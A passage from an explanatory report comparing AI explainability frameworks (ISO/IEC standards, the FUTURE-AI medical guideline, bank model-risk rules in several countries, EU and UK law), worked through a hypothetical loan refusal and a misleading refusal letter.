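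- **Completeness.** Are the two main factors enough, or does the reader need all three?
- **Depth.** Is it enough to name the missed payment, or should the lender also explain why it counts so heavily?
- **Reasoning path.** Does the reader need to follow the steps from the inputs to the decision?

The answers help decide the form, which may be numbers, pictures, text, a structured layout, examples or a tool for exploring. NIST's elements of style cover some of the same ground, but ISO/IEC goes on to connect the reader's needs with methods, which it sorts into four families:

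| Family | Approaches it includes | What the lender might do |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical analysis | Error analysis, special test datasets, ablation (removing part of a system to see what changes) | Compare the rates of wrong refusals for younger and older applicants |
| Post-hoc methods | Local and global explanations of a trained model | Compute SHAP contributions for one refusal, or fit a small decision tree to the whole network |
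| Inherently interpretable components | Legible models, meaningful models, models with explicit knowledge | Use the three-line formula |
| Architecture- and task-driven methods | Informative inputs, processing in several steps, richer outputs | Estimate separately whether the applicant can afford the loan and whether she is likely to repay, and report both |

TS 6254 treats explainability broadly because it includes empirical analysis. A table of error rates can help a developer or regulator understand a system, but it doesn't tell a rejected applicant why she was rejected. A company that reports having used "explainability methods from TS 6254" may therefore have produced no explanations for the people it makes decisions about.

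Practical limits, such as access to the model, also narrow the choice of method. A bank that rents a model over the internet and receives only its decisions has a closed box. The bank can use LIME or search for counterfactuals, but it can't use a method that examines the model's weights.

The architecture- and task-driven family contains two approaches with similar names. In a common design for rationale-based processing, one part of the system selects pieces of the input and another part decides using only those pieces. Nothing outside the selection can then affect the second part, though the selection itself may have odd causes. In rationale generation, a system outputs reasons alongside its decision. By ISO/IEC's definitions, those reasons are a rationale only if they identify what affected the decision. A fluent paragraph from a language model might be just a justification, so rationale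 generation, despite its name, doesn't guarantee a rationale.

### The annex on limitations

TS 6254 ends with an annex, "Concerns and limitations", which is informative, meaning it contains no requirements. In the draft of 3 March 2025, ISO/IEC (2025) divided the concerns into four groups, and the terms below come from its headings.

The first problems concern human psychology: "confirmation bias", "over-interpretation", "abhor a vacuum" and "misinterpretation". A loan officer who already distrusts an applicant may accept a weak explanation because it confirms that distrust. A reader may take a SHAP contribution of −0.8 to mean that missed payments cause people to default, when it only describes the model. People also tend to fill gaps, so an applicant who receives no reason may invent one, such as prejudice, and be hard to convince otherwise.

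The next group of headings in the draft covers "excessive persuasion", including how the effect varies with the reader's expertise. The policy letter about the postcode refusal carried this danger because it was clear, specific and true, so the applicant would have had little reason to question it. She might have been better off with a clumsy explanation, because she might then have asked for more information.

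The third group covers security and privacy. Explanations can help someone copy a model, as the research on gradients showed, and may reveal personal data. The last group covers communication, including ease of use and "information overload". A list of 130 factors ranked by importance could be accurate and still not help a defendant understand the decision. Leaving out information would reduce the overload, but it again raises the problem of who chooses what to omit.

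### ISO/IEC 12792 and transparency

Because TS 6254 leaves transparency out of explainability, the joint committee covers it in a separate document, ISO/IEC 12792, published in November 2025. This one is a full international standard. It sets out a taxonomy, or organised list, of the information that people might need about an AI system, at four levels:

- The context, such as effects on workers, consumers and the environment.
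- The system, including its intended purposes, limitations and precluded uses.
- The model, including the type of technology and how the developers built it.
- The datasets, including their origin, biases and preparation.

The levels are modular, so a bank that builds its loan system on a free general-purpose model can refer to that model's existing documentation and write its own account of what the whole system is for and where it shouldn't be used.

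CEN-CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025* (2025) also sets out reasons for withholding information. Source code may be proprietary, a contract may prevent a company from naming who funded a dataset, and publishing what data labellers earned may intrude on their privacy. An organisation can weigh the benefits of each disclosure against its drawbacks. This flexibility is sensible for a list that covers so many kinds of system, but it lets a lender decide that most of the list doesn't apply. Even full disclosure would give a refused applicant only general information, because the taxonomy describes systems rather than individual decisions.

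### Links to the AI Act

CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, worked with ISO/IEC on 12792 and adopted it unchanged as a European standard. National standards bodies had to do the same by May 2026. Companies that follow the standard will be legally presumed to meet the AI Act requirements it covers only if the European Commission also cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, says technical standards define how to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems in practice, and transparency is one of those requirements.

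The clearest documented links to the Act concern logging. The catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), a draft standard on recording events in AI systems, lists the AI Act as related legislation, while the entry for 12792 does not. A second draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), has detailed provisions on record-keeping. ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229:2025* (2025), an entry from Serbia's standards institute, gives its scope as a framework for trustworthy AI, logging, transparency and human oversight. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported in June that neither logging standard was final. Logs would help a lender reconstruct the rationale for a decision later if they recorded the inputs and the model version.

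TS 6254 seems to have no comparable link. Its introduction mentions helping organisations meet regulatory requirements, but its foreword credits only ISO/IEC's AI subcommittee and no European partner. A software supplier could use it to choose an explanation method for a bank, but would have to show separately that the method satisfies Article 13.

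## Expert frameworks for medicine and banking

Experts who write for a single field can be more specific than a standards committee, because they know who will read an explanation and what that person has to decide. In medicine the reader is usually a doctor, and in banking it is often a risk manager or a government supervisor. These readers also have other ways to check whether a system works, so it is less obvious how much explanation they need.

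### How the FUTURE-AI panel reached agreement

The FUTURE-AI guideline for healthcare came from 117 experts in 50 countries, including AI scientists, clinical researchers, ethicists and social scientists. They reached agreement over 24 months through a modified Delphi process, in which experts vote and comment on proposals and the organisers revise them between rounds (Lekadir, Frangi and colleagues, 2025, *FUTURE-AI*).

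The process had eight rounds. Eighteen experts from five European medical imaging projects first drafted 55 recommendations. The panel then grew to 72, and a survey of its members reduced the list to 22 and identified 16 points of dispute. The panel next widened the scope from imaging to healthcare in general, which brought the number to 30. Another 44 experts, including patient advocates, voted and commented on these, and four online meetings in June 2023 dealt with the remaining disputes. In the final vote, every recommendation passed with less than 5% disagreement.

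That is a high level of agreement for such a large group, but the process favoured advice that few people would object to. The organisers discarded the proposals that drew heavy criticism in the survey, most of which named specific methods. The panel also dropped a proposal for third parties to carry out clinical evaluations, because it seemed impractical on a large scale, especially where resources are limited. The result is a list of good practices with few fixed tests.

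The initials of the six principles spell the guideline's name:

| Principle | What developers should aim for | For software that looks for tumours in scans |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Similar performance for different groups of people | Check that it finds tumours equally well in different ethnic groups |
| Universality | A tool that works outside the place where they built it | Test it on scans from other hospitals |
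| Traceability | Records and monitoring from development to daily use | Log each prediction and what the doctor decided |
| Usability | A tool that clinicians can use efficiently and safely | Train radiologists to use it and let them overrule it |
| Robustness | Steady performance when the inputs vary | Try it on scans from older machines |
| Explainability | Clinically meaningful information about the logic behind decisions | Ask radiologists whether they need to know why it marked an area |

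### Deciding whether a tool needs explanations

Lekadir and colleagues want developers of medical tools to ask users and specialists at the design stage whether explanations are necessary. For example, they say software that outlines structures in an image may not need explanations, but they call them critical for software that makes a diagnosis. The distinction makes sense, since a radiologist can see whether an outline follows the edge of a kidney but can't see why a program suspects cancer.

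If a tool does need explanations, developers and users should decide in advance whether the purpose is to describe the model as a whole or to explain each decision, which method suits that purpose, and what dangers to watch for, such as doctors relying too heavily on the AI. Different users may also need different explanations. Lekadir and colleagues suggest heat maps (such as saliency maps) for clinicians and feature attributions for patients.

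Developers should then test their explanations, first with computational methods that check whether the explanations are correct, and then by studying how they affect users' satisfaction, confidence and clinical performance. This order is a good one, since satisfaction ratings can't detect a false explanation. Faults to look for include explanations that make no clinical sense, change when there is a little noise in the input, or make doctors overconfident in a result. The guideline doesn't define a passing result for either kind of test.

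The panel also rated each practice as "recommended" or "highly recommended", once for research prototypes and once for tools intended for patients. For patient tools, it highly recommended 26 of the 30 practices, but testing the explanations was only "recommended". It highly recommended testing the tool itself on outside data even for prototypes. A developer could therefore agree with doctors that a diagnostic tool needs heat maps, add them, and never test whether they are correct, while still following every practice the panel highly recommended.

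### Explanation or validation

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam made a respectable argument that thorough validation of an AI tool is a better source of confidence than current methods of explaining its decisions. They were responding to claims that explanations would earn health workers' trust, make AI decisions transparent and reduce bias. They argued that current methods are unlikely to achieve any of this for decisions about individual patients.

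Suppose a program diagnoses pneumonia from a chest X-ray, and its heat map highlights the lower left lung. A radiologist who sees cloudiness there will probably assume the program detected it too, but the map, like those in the UK cancer example, doesn't show what the program responded to. The radiologist becomes more confident without learning whether the program's reasons were good.

Babic and colleagues made a similar case in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, also from 2021. They pointed out that a substantial proportion of the AI devices cleared or approved by the US Food and Drug Administration are black boxes, so requiring explanations would in practice mean requiring post-hoc ones. They called what doctors would gain from these explanations "ersatz understanding", as quoted in Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*.

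This argument is strongest against local explanations that a busy doctor has to accept or reject on the spot. It is weaker when a developer examines explanations from thousands of scans and notices that they often highlight the hospital's label in the corner. The developer doesn't have to trust the heat maps, because covering the labels and running the program again would show whether the labels affect its results.

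*Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) defends explanations against these criticisms, including doubts about whether they belong in guidelines and standards. The best evidence for this position is probably Lipton's pneumonia model, with its misleading rule about asthma. Doctors at other hospitals presumably treat asthma patients aggressively too, so the model would pass external validation on their records. A trial in which the model decided who got urgent care could expose the fault, but only by putting patients at risk, whereas anyone who could read the rule would have known to question it.

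The example supports interpretable models more clearly than it supports heat maps. It also shows that "validation" can mean different things. A comparison with past records tests whether a model predicts what happened under the old treatment, while a clinical trial tests whether patients do better when doctors use the model. A more accurate model won't necessarily lead to better care, because doctors might get better results from a slightly less accurate one if they could tell when to overrule it.

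The two camps are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Ghassemi co-authored the preprint of the *FUTURE-AI* guideline (Lekadir, Feragen and colleagues, 2023), which already contained both recommendations on explainability. A reasonable reading of the dispute is that no heat map can make up for missing validation, and that developers of a validated tool still have good reasons to look for strange rules inside it.

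Most of this debate concerns what doctors need. Ploug and Holm (2025) argue in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI* that current concepts of explainability can't accommodate patients' interests. Patients may care less about which pixels influenced a diagnosis than about whether it is reliable and what it means for their treatment. The UK citizens' juries also prioritized reliability.

### Banking rules that assume someone understands the model

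Banks used statistical models long before neural networks became common. Supervisors worry about "model risk", the danger of losses or bad decisions when a model is wrong or staff misuse it. For example, a wrong model can lead a bank to underestimate how many borrowers will default and hold too little money to absorb the losses.

In *Managing explanations* (2025), Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues examined how rules on model risk apply to AI. They wrote the paper for the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks. It presents their own views and proposes changes for supervisors to consider, so it sets no requirements for banks.

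They define explainability as how far a person can explain why a model produced an output, and interpretability as how far a person can understand how the model works internally. They acknowledge that NIST uses the two words the other way round.

The paper reviews guidelines from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the US. Only a couple of these mention explainability, but all of them give people duties that are hard to carry out without it:

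| Who | What the rules generally expect | With the three-line loan formula |
|---|---|---|
| Board and senior managers | Understand the model well enough to challenge it | Ask why income counts for so little |
| Developers | Document its theory, assumptions, logic and limitations | Write down the three weights and how they chose them |
| Independent validators | Judge whether the design is sound | Check the penalty for a missed payment against past defaults |
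| Staff who use it | Question its assumptions when results look wrong | Ask why someone with no credit history scored so well |

These rules were based on the assumption that an expert could inspect each part of a model, and were not written to regulate explanations. That assumption was reasonable for a formula like the lender's. In a neural network, however, the effect of a missed payment may depend on everything else in the application and involve thousands of weights, so a validator has no single penalty to check.

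Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found that existing guidelines also don't explicitly cover a firm's responsibility to customers affected by a model's output. They think the guidelines should, and suggest that a counterfactual explanation may suit ordinary people better than a technical one.

### How complex models strain the rules

A bank could try to fill the gap with SHAP, LIME or counterfactual explanations. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list five weaknesses of such methods. Their explanations may be inaccurate or misleading, may change drastically after a small change in the input, and may not hold for a wider population, and there is no accepted measure of whether they are correct. The paper therefore suggests that banks may need several methods at once. That helps if the methods have different faults, but the bank still has to decide which explanation to rely on when they disagree.

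Large language models generate each word partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers, and a validator may not be able to reproduce a result. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also warn that any reasoning these models produce may be, in ISO/IEC's terms, a justification rather than a rationale.

Some of the difficulties come from the rules themselves. Supervisors expect banks to rate their models by risk and examine the riskier ones more closely. Complexity raises the rating, so a black box used for important decisions faces the most demanding checks, even though validators are least able to check it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call this "somewhat" ironic, but a better arrangement is hard to see, since the alternative would be to relax the checks on models that nobody understands.

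Banks must also follow set procedures when they change a model, but some AI models update themselves as new data arrive. If every update counts as a change, the bank may never finish validating the model. If no update counts, the model in use could end up very different from the one the validators approved.

Many banks also buy their models. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates UK financial firms, half of the respondents had only a partial understanding of the AI they used, because other companies had supplied the models. At the time of the paper, national guidelines on this differed. US regulators recognised that banks might have to rely more on comparing a purchased model with others and on changing its inputs to see how it responds. Japan accepted validation based on the best information available. In the United Arab Emirates, a bank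 that didn't fully understand a purchased model had to treat it as unfit for purpose. The UAE rule gives suppliers a strong reason to disclose more, but if applied strictly, it would probably exclude most large language models.

### When less explanation would be acceptable

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would begin by making developers justify complexity. A bank that wanted to use a neural network would compare it with simpler models in various scenarios and show how much better it performed. The paper cites Canadian work that, like Rudin, questions whether complex models always predict better. A fair comparison would test whether each model's added complexity improves its predictions.

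If the complex model does win, the paper proposes that supervisors could grant an "explainability waiver", which would let a bank use a model that falls short of the usual standard. A waiver would depend on several conditions:

- The model performs unambiguously and significantly better than simpler, more traditional ones.
- It falls only a limited way short of the standard for explanations.
- The supervisor has taken into account how risky the use is.
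- The bank adds enough safeguards to make up for the missing explanation.

These safeguards could include continuous monitoring, better control of data, human oversight, and frequent tests of whether the outputs stay consistent, some of them run by outside firms. Automatic "circuit breakers" would stop the model in extreme or unexpected situations. If a model could seriously harm customers or the bank, the bank should be ready to stop using it as soon as a fault appears. A lender could prepare by keeping its old three-line formula as a backup.

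The proposal is realistic about what banks gain from better predictions, but its main conditions are vague. A supervisor would have to distinguish a limited shortfall in explanation from a serious one, but according to the paper, there are no universally accepted measures of whether an explanation is correct or complete. Consistency is also a weak substitute, because a network that refused everyone in one postcode every time would easily pass a repeatability test.

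Human oversight is another doubtful safeguard. A loan officer who sees a score without reasons can only accept it or use their own judgement, and neither corrects the model's particular mistakes. Alexander (2026) reports in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, suggested that overall accountability matters more. Accountability gives the bank a reason to avoid mistakes but doesn't help the loan officer find them.

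The paper's most concrete safeguard applies to capital, the money that banks must have available to absorb losses. Riskier loans require more of it, and some banks use their own models to calculate how much. Regulators already set an "output floor", which stops a bank's own figure from falling too far below the one from a standard formula. If the standard formula requires £100 million and the bank's neural network calculates £60 million, a 70% floor means the bank must hold £70 million. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest a stricter floor for complex AI models. A floor of 85%, for example, would raise the requirement to £85 million. Supervisors could also allow such models only for certain types of risk.

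A capital floor limits the damage a bad model can do even if nobody understands the model. It works because more money can fix a capital shortage. It does not protect someone wrongly refused a loan, because it affects the bank's total capital and not the decision about any one applicant.

### India's "understandable by design"

India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), appointed a committee in December 2024 to propose a framework, known as FREE-AI, for AI in finance. Outlook Money reports that the committee's findings came out on 13 August 2025 and included 26 recommendations. According to the RBI, the committee drew on two surveys and extensive consultation, and based its work on seven principles called "sutras", one of which is "Understandable by Design".

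The law firm Khaitan & Co (2025) summarises the principle as requiring AI systems to be understandable to the organisations that deploy them. "By design" suggests that a bank should consider this when it builds or buys a system, rather than add SHAP afterwards to a model it already wants to use. That is closer to Rudin's position than to a waiver. But the principle doesn't define "understandable", and a bank might argue that it understands a neural network well enough if it knows the training data, the error rates and the main features.

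Another sutra favours responsible innovation over cautious restraint, so the committee was evidently not trying to keep complex models out of banking. The committee also held that organisations should answer for their systems' decisions, however autonomous the systems are. Mondaq lists AI disclosures by regulated firms among the short-term recommendations.

The Indian principle and the Financial Stability Institute paper differ mainly on what should happen when a model cannot be understood. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe conditions under which a bank could still use it, whereas the sutra, as Khaitan & Co word it, contains no exception for a model that performs better. The sutra is a committee's recommendation, though, so the Reserve Bank can decide how strictly to apply it. Both focus first on whether the bank understands the model, so a risk department could fully understand a system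 while a rejected borrower learns nothing from the refusal letter.

### The US guidance of 2026

US supervisors have since replaced the rules that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which supersedes guidance from 2011 and is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The agencies still expect validators to assess whether a model's design is sound, but accept that examining its theory may not always be practical. For some models, measures of interpretability or a comparison with other models may work better.

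The new guidance also describes "outcomes analysis", in which a bank compares a model's outputs with what actually happened. This parallels the medical case for validation, and a bank can do it even when the model is a black box. But all of the guidance is advisory. The agencies write that it contains no enforceable standards and that they won't criticise a bank merely for not following it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law.

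Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists what the agencies withdrew, including a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring and the model risk booklet from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) handbook for bank examiners. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues had used the booklet as an example because it called for deciding whether a hard-to-evaluate model was explainable enough for its particular use. Its withdrawal removed one of the few supervisory texts that dealt directly with explainability.

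The April guidance doesn't cover generative AI or AI agents, which the agencies considered too new and fast-changing. *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models* reports that the agencies planned a separate request for information about AI. In the autumn, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for "Super Intelligence", the US administration's term for AI. The framework is meant mostly for generative AI and agents, and the uses it covers include credit decisions.

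The OCC suggests that banks could apply stronger controls where a failure would have worse consequences. It also suggests that they may classify a system's risk by those consequences, its independence and the degree of human oversight, rather than by its technical sophistication. A simple program that can move money may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The framework's 16 components include testing, documentation and transparency, but none has "explainability" in its title.

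US lenders still have a separate duty to tell applicants why they were refused. A bank could satisfy its examiner with good figures on defaults but break consumer law by sending a letter that gives only vague reasons for a refusal.

### What checking the results can replace

Doctors and bank supervisors can often test a system without knowing its reasons. A biopsy can show whether a shadow on a scan was a tumour, and a bank eventually learns which borrowers repaid. An applicant who is refused a loan has no comparable way to test the decision.

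Results are also missing for some of the people who most need them. Suppose a lender's neural network receives 1,000 applications, approves 600 and refuses 400. After two years, 24 of the 600 borrowers have defaulted, a rate of 4%, compared with 6% under the old formula. The network is apparently better at choosing whom to accept. But the lender can't know how many of the other 400 would have repaid, and the default rate might look just as good if the network had refused everyone from certain postcodes. To find out, the lender could approve a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse and accept some losses. Hospitals have a similar problem if only patients with a positive scan get a biopsy, though they can follow up the others and count the tumours that appear later.

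The recipient's position also matters. A doctor who doubts an explanation can order another test, and usually wants the same outcome as the patient. The interests of a bank and its supervisor are less aligned, because a lower risk estimate saves the bank money and gives it a reason to choose a flattering explanation. But the supervisor can demand access to the model and test it. The option of testing makes it easier to accept less explanation for a diagnostic tool or a capital model, as long as someone runs the tests. A refused borrower can't order a second test or inspect the model, and usually has to rely on the reasons in the refusal letter.

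## The frameworks compared on one loan refusal

The refused applicant earns £40,000, has a debt ratio of 30% and one missed payment, and scores 0.7 below the lender's pass mark. How much she learns about the refusal depends heavily on which framework the lender follows. A few entitle her to reasons. The rest concern software, supervisors or other professions, and would help her only if somebody passed the information on to her.

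### What the lender would have to give

Under the Harvard proposal, the applicant would first need some reason to suspect a mistake. Doshi-Velez and Kortz give the example of a lender that refuses someone without checking her credit report. With evidence like that, the applicant could make the lender tell her how her income, debts and missed payment affected the result, ideally in order of importance. The lender's explanation would be inadequate if its reasons stopped holding after a small change in her circumstances.

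In the EU, she could ask for an explanation of a fully automated refusal without any prior suspicion. The lender would have to concisely explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. A bare formula, a general brochure or a false reason would not be enough. Where Article 86 of the AI Act applies, the lender must also describe the AI system's role, so even a letter that explained the refusal well would fall short if it didn't mention that software had produced the score. The EU expert group's "suitable explanation" is so loose a standard that almost any answer would meet it.

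In the UK, the lender should give its reasons and a contact for human review without being asked, and have the other four types of explanation ready. According to ICO's *Explaining decisions made with AI summary*, organisations that explain nothing risk regulatory action, damage to their reputation and "disengagement by the public". The risk of explaining badly is less clear, because the guidance only describes good practice.

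NIST's principles apply to the lender's software, which should give correct reasons that the intended reader, who may be a loan officer, can understand. The software would violate the principles if it scored applicants it wasn't built to assess, such as those with no credit history.

IEEE 7001 has no effect until the lender claims a level. If the lender claims level 3 for users, it must give the applicant a brief, immediate reason for the refusal. ISO/IEC TS 6254 would help the lender's engineers work out what the applicant needs to know and choose a method for explaining the decision, but it contains no requirement that they could fail to meet.

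The medical guideline applies to a loan only by analogy. Before building the system, a lender that followed it would ask loan officers and applicants whether they need explanations, and would later test the ones it provides. Bank supervisors would expect the lender's validators to be able to defend the penalty for a missed payment, perhaps by comparing it with past defaults. Of these three frameworks, only US consumer credit law would get the applicant a letter, and it requires the lender's main reasons to be specific and accurate.

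With the three-line formula, the lender can easily meet nearly all of these demands, because its staff can see the reasons for a refusal in the calculation. The exception is NIST's principle on knowledge limits, which the lender could meet only by adding a check for missing credit histories.

### A letter with the wrong number

Now suppose the lender replaces the formula with a black box that produces much the same scores. The lender's letter to the applicant gives a single reason, "debt ratio above 25%". She repays £12,000 a year. If she pays off enough debt to cut this to £10,000, her ratio will be 25% and her score will rise to −0.45, but the lender will still refuse her. With her income and her missed payment, she needs a ratio of 16%, or repayments of £6,400 a year, to be approved.

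The lender need not have lied. Its explanation software may have summarized thousands of past decisions in a short rule. If the lender had refused 90 of every 100 applicants with ratios above 25%, the rule would describe those decisions quite well but still mislead this applicant about her next application.

The letter is accurate if read narrowly, since her ratio is above 25% and her debts did lower her score. But most people would wrongly take it to mean that the lender has a 25% limit and that getting below it would be enough. The letter also leaves out the missed payment, which, compared with the average applicant, lowered her score more than her debts did.

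The letter fails most clearly under the GDPR, because the lender never "actually applied" a limit of 25%. The letter resembles the kind of counterfactual explanation that the Court of Justice suggested, but it gives the wrong figure.

The letter also fails in the UK, where the ICO's *The principles to follow* calls for "a truthful and meaningful explanation". The lender could perhaps defend the letter as truthful, but would struggle to call it meaningful. The ICO wants reasons to help people change their behaviour and get a better result, and this applicant would pay off thousands of pounds without getting one.

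The Harvard group's test reveals the same fault. Suppose the letter is read as a rule that approves everyone with a ratio of 25% or less. For this applicant, the rule and the black box both refuse at 30% and both approve at 16% or below, but from just above 16% up to 25%, the rule approves and the black box refuses. A cut from 30% to 25% seems small enough to fall within the test, so the explanation isn't locally faithful. However, Doshi-Velez and Kortz would let regulators require faithfulness in only a certain share of cases, and this letter could be one of the permitted errors. If she reapplied at 25% and the lender refused her again, she would at least have the evidence of a mistake that the proposal requires.

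NIST requires an explanation that "correctly reflects the reason for generating the output", and an explanation that cites a nonexistent limit doesn't meet that requirement. The lender's best defence would be that Phillips and colleagues allow simple explanations that "lack nuances". That would excuse leaving out the missed payment more easily than it would excuse the number, because the number is wrong, not just incomplete.

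US credit law treats the two faults differently. The rules allow a lender to compare the applicant with people who only just passed. In the earlier example, that comparison made the debt ratio the main reason and gave the missed payment no weight, so leaving out the missed payment could be lawful. The 25% figure is much harder to defend, because the reasons must be accurate.

Under Article 86, the letter is easier to challenge for what it omits than for the false limit it gives. It doesn't mention the AI system, and it leaves out the missed payment, which was surely one of the "main elements" of the decision. The article contains no phrase like "actually applied", although a court would probably find that a false limit isn't "clear and meaningful".

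Other frameworks might let the letter through:

- Under ISO/IEC TS 6254, it depends on what else the lender has written down. If the lender has a policy of refusing everyone with a ratio above 25%, the letter is a justification and so counts as an explanation, even though the black box doesn't follow the policy. Without one, a ratio above 25% isn't sufficient for a refusal, since someone with the same debt ratio and missed payment but an income of £60,000 would pass.
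- Under IEEE 7001, the letter's reason could earn level 3 if it appeared on screen straight after the refusal and the assessor checked only that a reason was there. Level 4 would protect the applicant better. She could enter a ratio of 25% and, if the function ran the real model, see that she would still fail.
- The EU expert group wanted decisions to be explainable only "to the extent possible", and accepted other measures for black boxes. A lender that kept good logs could argue that it owed no reasons, so an imperfect one did no harm.
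- A bank supervisor might never see the letter. Model-risk rules mostly concern losses to the bank, and a creditworthy applicant who gives up does not appear among the defaults.

### The demands side by side

| Framework | Who may ask | What triggers the duty | What the lender explains | Must it be true to the system? | Must the system admit its limits? | How anyone tests compliance | Legal force |
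|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard proposal | Someone the decision harmed | Harm, a possible remedy and some sign of error | How inputs affected one decision | Yes, in similar cases | No | Compare the explanation's predictions with the model's | None |
| EU expert group | People affected | A significant impact on someone's life | The decision process and the reasons for using AI | Not stated | The organisation tells people about them | Self-assessment | None |
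| GDPR Article 15(1)(h) | The person concerned | An automated decision | The procedure and principles applied to their data | Yes | No | Regulator or court | Binding in the EU |
| AI Act Article 86 | The person affected | A harmful decision based on a high-risk system | The system's role and the decision's main elements | Not stated | No | Regulator or court | Binding, but possibly not for existing systems |
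| UK guidance | The person affected, who need not ask | An AI-assisted decision about someone | Six types, each with process and outcome | Yes | The organisation reports accuracy and uncertainty | The organisation's records | Good practice, with binding data protection law behind it |
| NIST principles | The intended reader | A system that someone intends or requires to be explainable | The output, the process or both | Yes | Yes, by not answering | Research measures with no pass mark | None |
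| IEEE 7001 | Five groups, including users and investigators | The organisation adopts the standard | Depends on the level | In the definition, but not in the user levels | No separate test | Yes or no for each level | Voluntary |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Anyone with an interest in the system | Someone needs an explanation | A rationale or a justification | Only for a rationale | No | Nothing to comply with | Voluntary |
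| FUTURE-AI | Clinicians and patients | Users and specialists think it necessary | The model or one decision | Developers should test this | Not under explainability | Tests the developer chooses | Voluntary |
| Bank model-risk rules | Validators, managers and supervisors | The bank relies on a model | Design, assumptions and limitations | Validators examine the model itself | The bank documents them | Validation and comparison with results | Mostly advisory |

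Documents with no legal force, such as the Harvard proposal and IEEE 7001, set the most exact tests. The binding laws use words like "concise" and "meaningful", which a court has to interpret. Only NIST makes it a principle that a system should not operate beyond its limits, while the other frameworks at most call for a description of those limits.

The frameworks also disagree about how serious a decision must be before it needs explaining, but the loan example doesn't show this because they all treat a refusal as serious enough. For trivial decisions, the EU expert group and NIST ask for little or nothing. The ICO's *Explaining decisions made with artificial intelligence* (2022) asks for basic reasons and a responsible contact even for product recommendations, and points out that an advertiser might show leadership jobs mainly to men. The ICO's caution seems justified in that example, because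 a woman who never sees the advertisement can't know she has anything to complain about.

### Where the frameworks agree

All the frameworks accept that an explanation has to suit its audience, but their standards differ. The ICO has the most vulnerable readers in mind. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) argues that legal explanations need not be fully personal and may be written for an "average" customer. A letter that uses "debt ratio" without defining it might meet the paper's standard but not the ICO's.

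The frameworks also agree that no single method is enough. The ICO wrote that there is "no one-size-fits-all approach", and Phillips and colleagues used almost the same words. This makes it hard for a lender to comply just by using SHAP. Sovrano and colleagues provide some support for this view. They rated the ten methods that appeared in at least ten of 30 surveys, scoring each from 1 to 5 on seven properties, and none scored 4 or more on all seven. SHAP scored 5 for naming only inputs that mattered and 5 for leaving none out, but only 3 for completeness. DiCE, which searches for counterfactuals, also scored 5 for naming only inputs that mattered, but 1 for stability, so two similar applicants could receive quite different advice.

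These scores are expert opinions, not measurements. The three researchers asked ChatGPT for initial scores, then changed every one after checking the literature, and they caution that the scores only compare these methods with one another. But the properties they scored are useful for describing what is wrong with the letter. The letter names an input that mattered, so it satisfies the first property, but it leaves out the missed payment, so it fails the second. Neither property clearly covers the false limit of 25%, because both are mainly about which inputs an explanation mentions.

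Most of the frameworks cover process as well as outcome. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) quotes an example about a refused loan from the EU's data protection working party. In that example, the lender must be able to explain the credit score and its rationale. It also tells the applicant that scoring helps it lend fairly and responsibly, and that it regularly tests its methods. The Harvard group is the main exception, because it limited "explanation" to the particular decision.

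This agreement is weaker than it looks, because the UK guidance includes information about the process alongside the reasons, while NIST's principles use "and/or", which allows that information to replace the reasons. Adding a paragraph about regular testing to the 25% letter would make it more persuasive without correcting anything in it.

### True reasons or adequate ones

Phillips and colleagues identified a key disagreement in earlier work over whether it matters more for an explanation to be accurate or understood. With ISO/IEC's justifications, an explanation could also be clear and correct about the lender's policy without being correct about the system.

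There is a reasonable case for accepting this. A judge may mainly want to know whether the lender was entitled to refuse, and a lawful policy that covers the applicant's situation shows that it was. Courts have always had to accept such reasons from people because nobody can inspect a loan officer's thoughts. A policy is also easier to debate in public than the behaviour of a neural network.

But the refused applicant also wants to know what to change and whether the lender treats other people the same way. Citing the 25% policy answers neither question if the black box approves someone with a 30% ratio and a higher income. That approval would show that the lender doesn't follow the policy in practice, and the applicant could fairly complain that the lender had enforced it only against her.

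The lender should therefore find the true reasons for the refusal first, and then cite the policy to justify them. If the reasons don't match the policy, the lender has found a fault in its system and shouldn't send the letter yet.

### Duties on the system or on the organisation

The frameworks also differ in who or what has to comply. IEEE's levels describe a product, and Phillips and colleagues write that their principles "do not pertain to the system's usage during deployment". The GDPR and the UK guidance put the duty on an organisation.

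Suppose two banks use the same software, which produces accurate and readable reasons for every refusal. One bank sends them to applicants, and the other leaves them in a database. The software satisfies NIST's principles equally well at both banks, but the second bank breaks EU law if an applicant asks for the reasons and gets none. Suppose a third bank's software gives no reasons, but an analyst reruns each disputed case by hand and writes the applicant an accurate letter. That bank can comply with the GDPR even though its software fails NIST's first principle.

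Duties on the organisation protect the applicant better, because she deals with the bank and has no contract with its supplier. Duties on the system matter to the bank, which would have to answer to the applicant even if the 25% figure came from a supplier's explanation tool. It could hold the supplier responsible only if their contract required accurate explanations. A bank could therefore use NIST's principles or an IEEE level when it buys software, and the UK guidance when it writes to customers.

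### Pass marks or judgement

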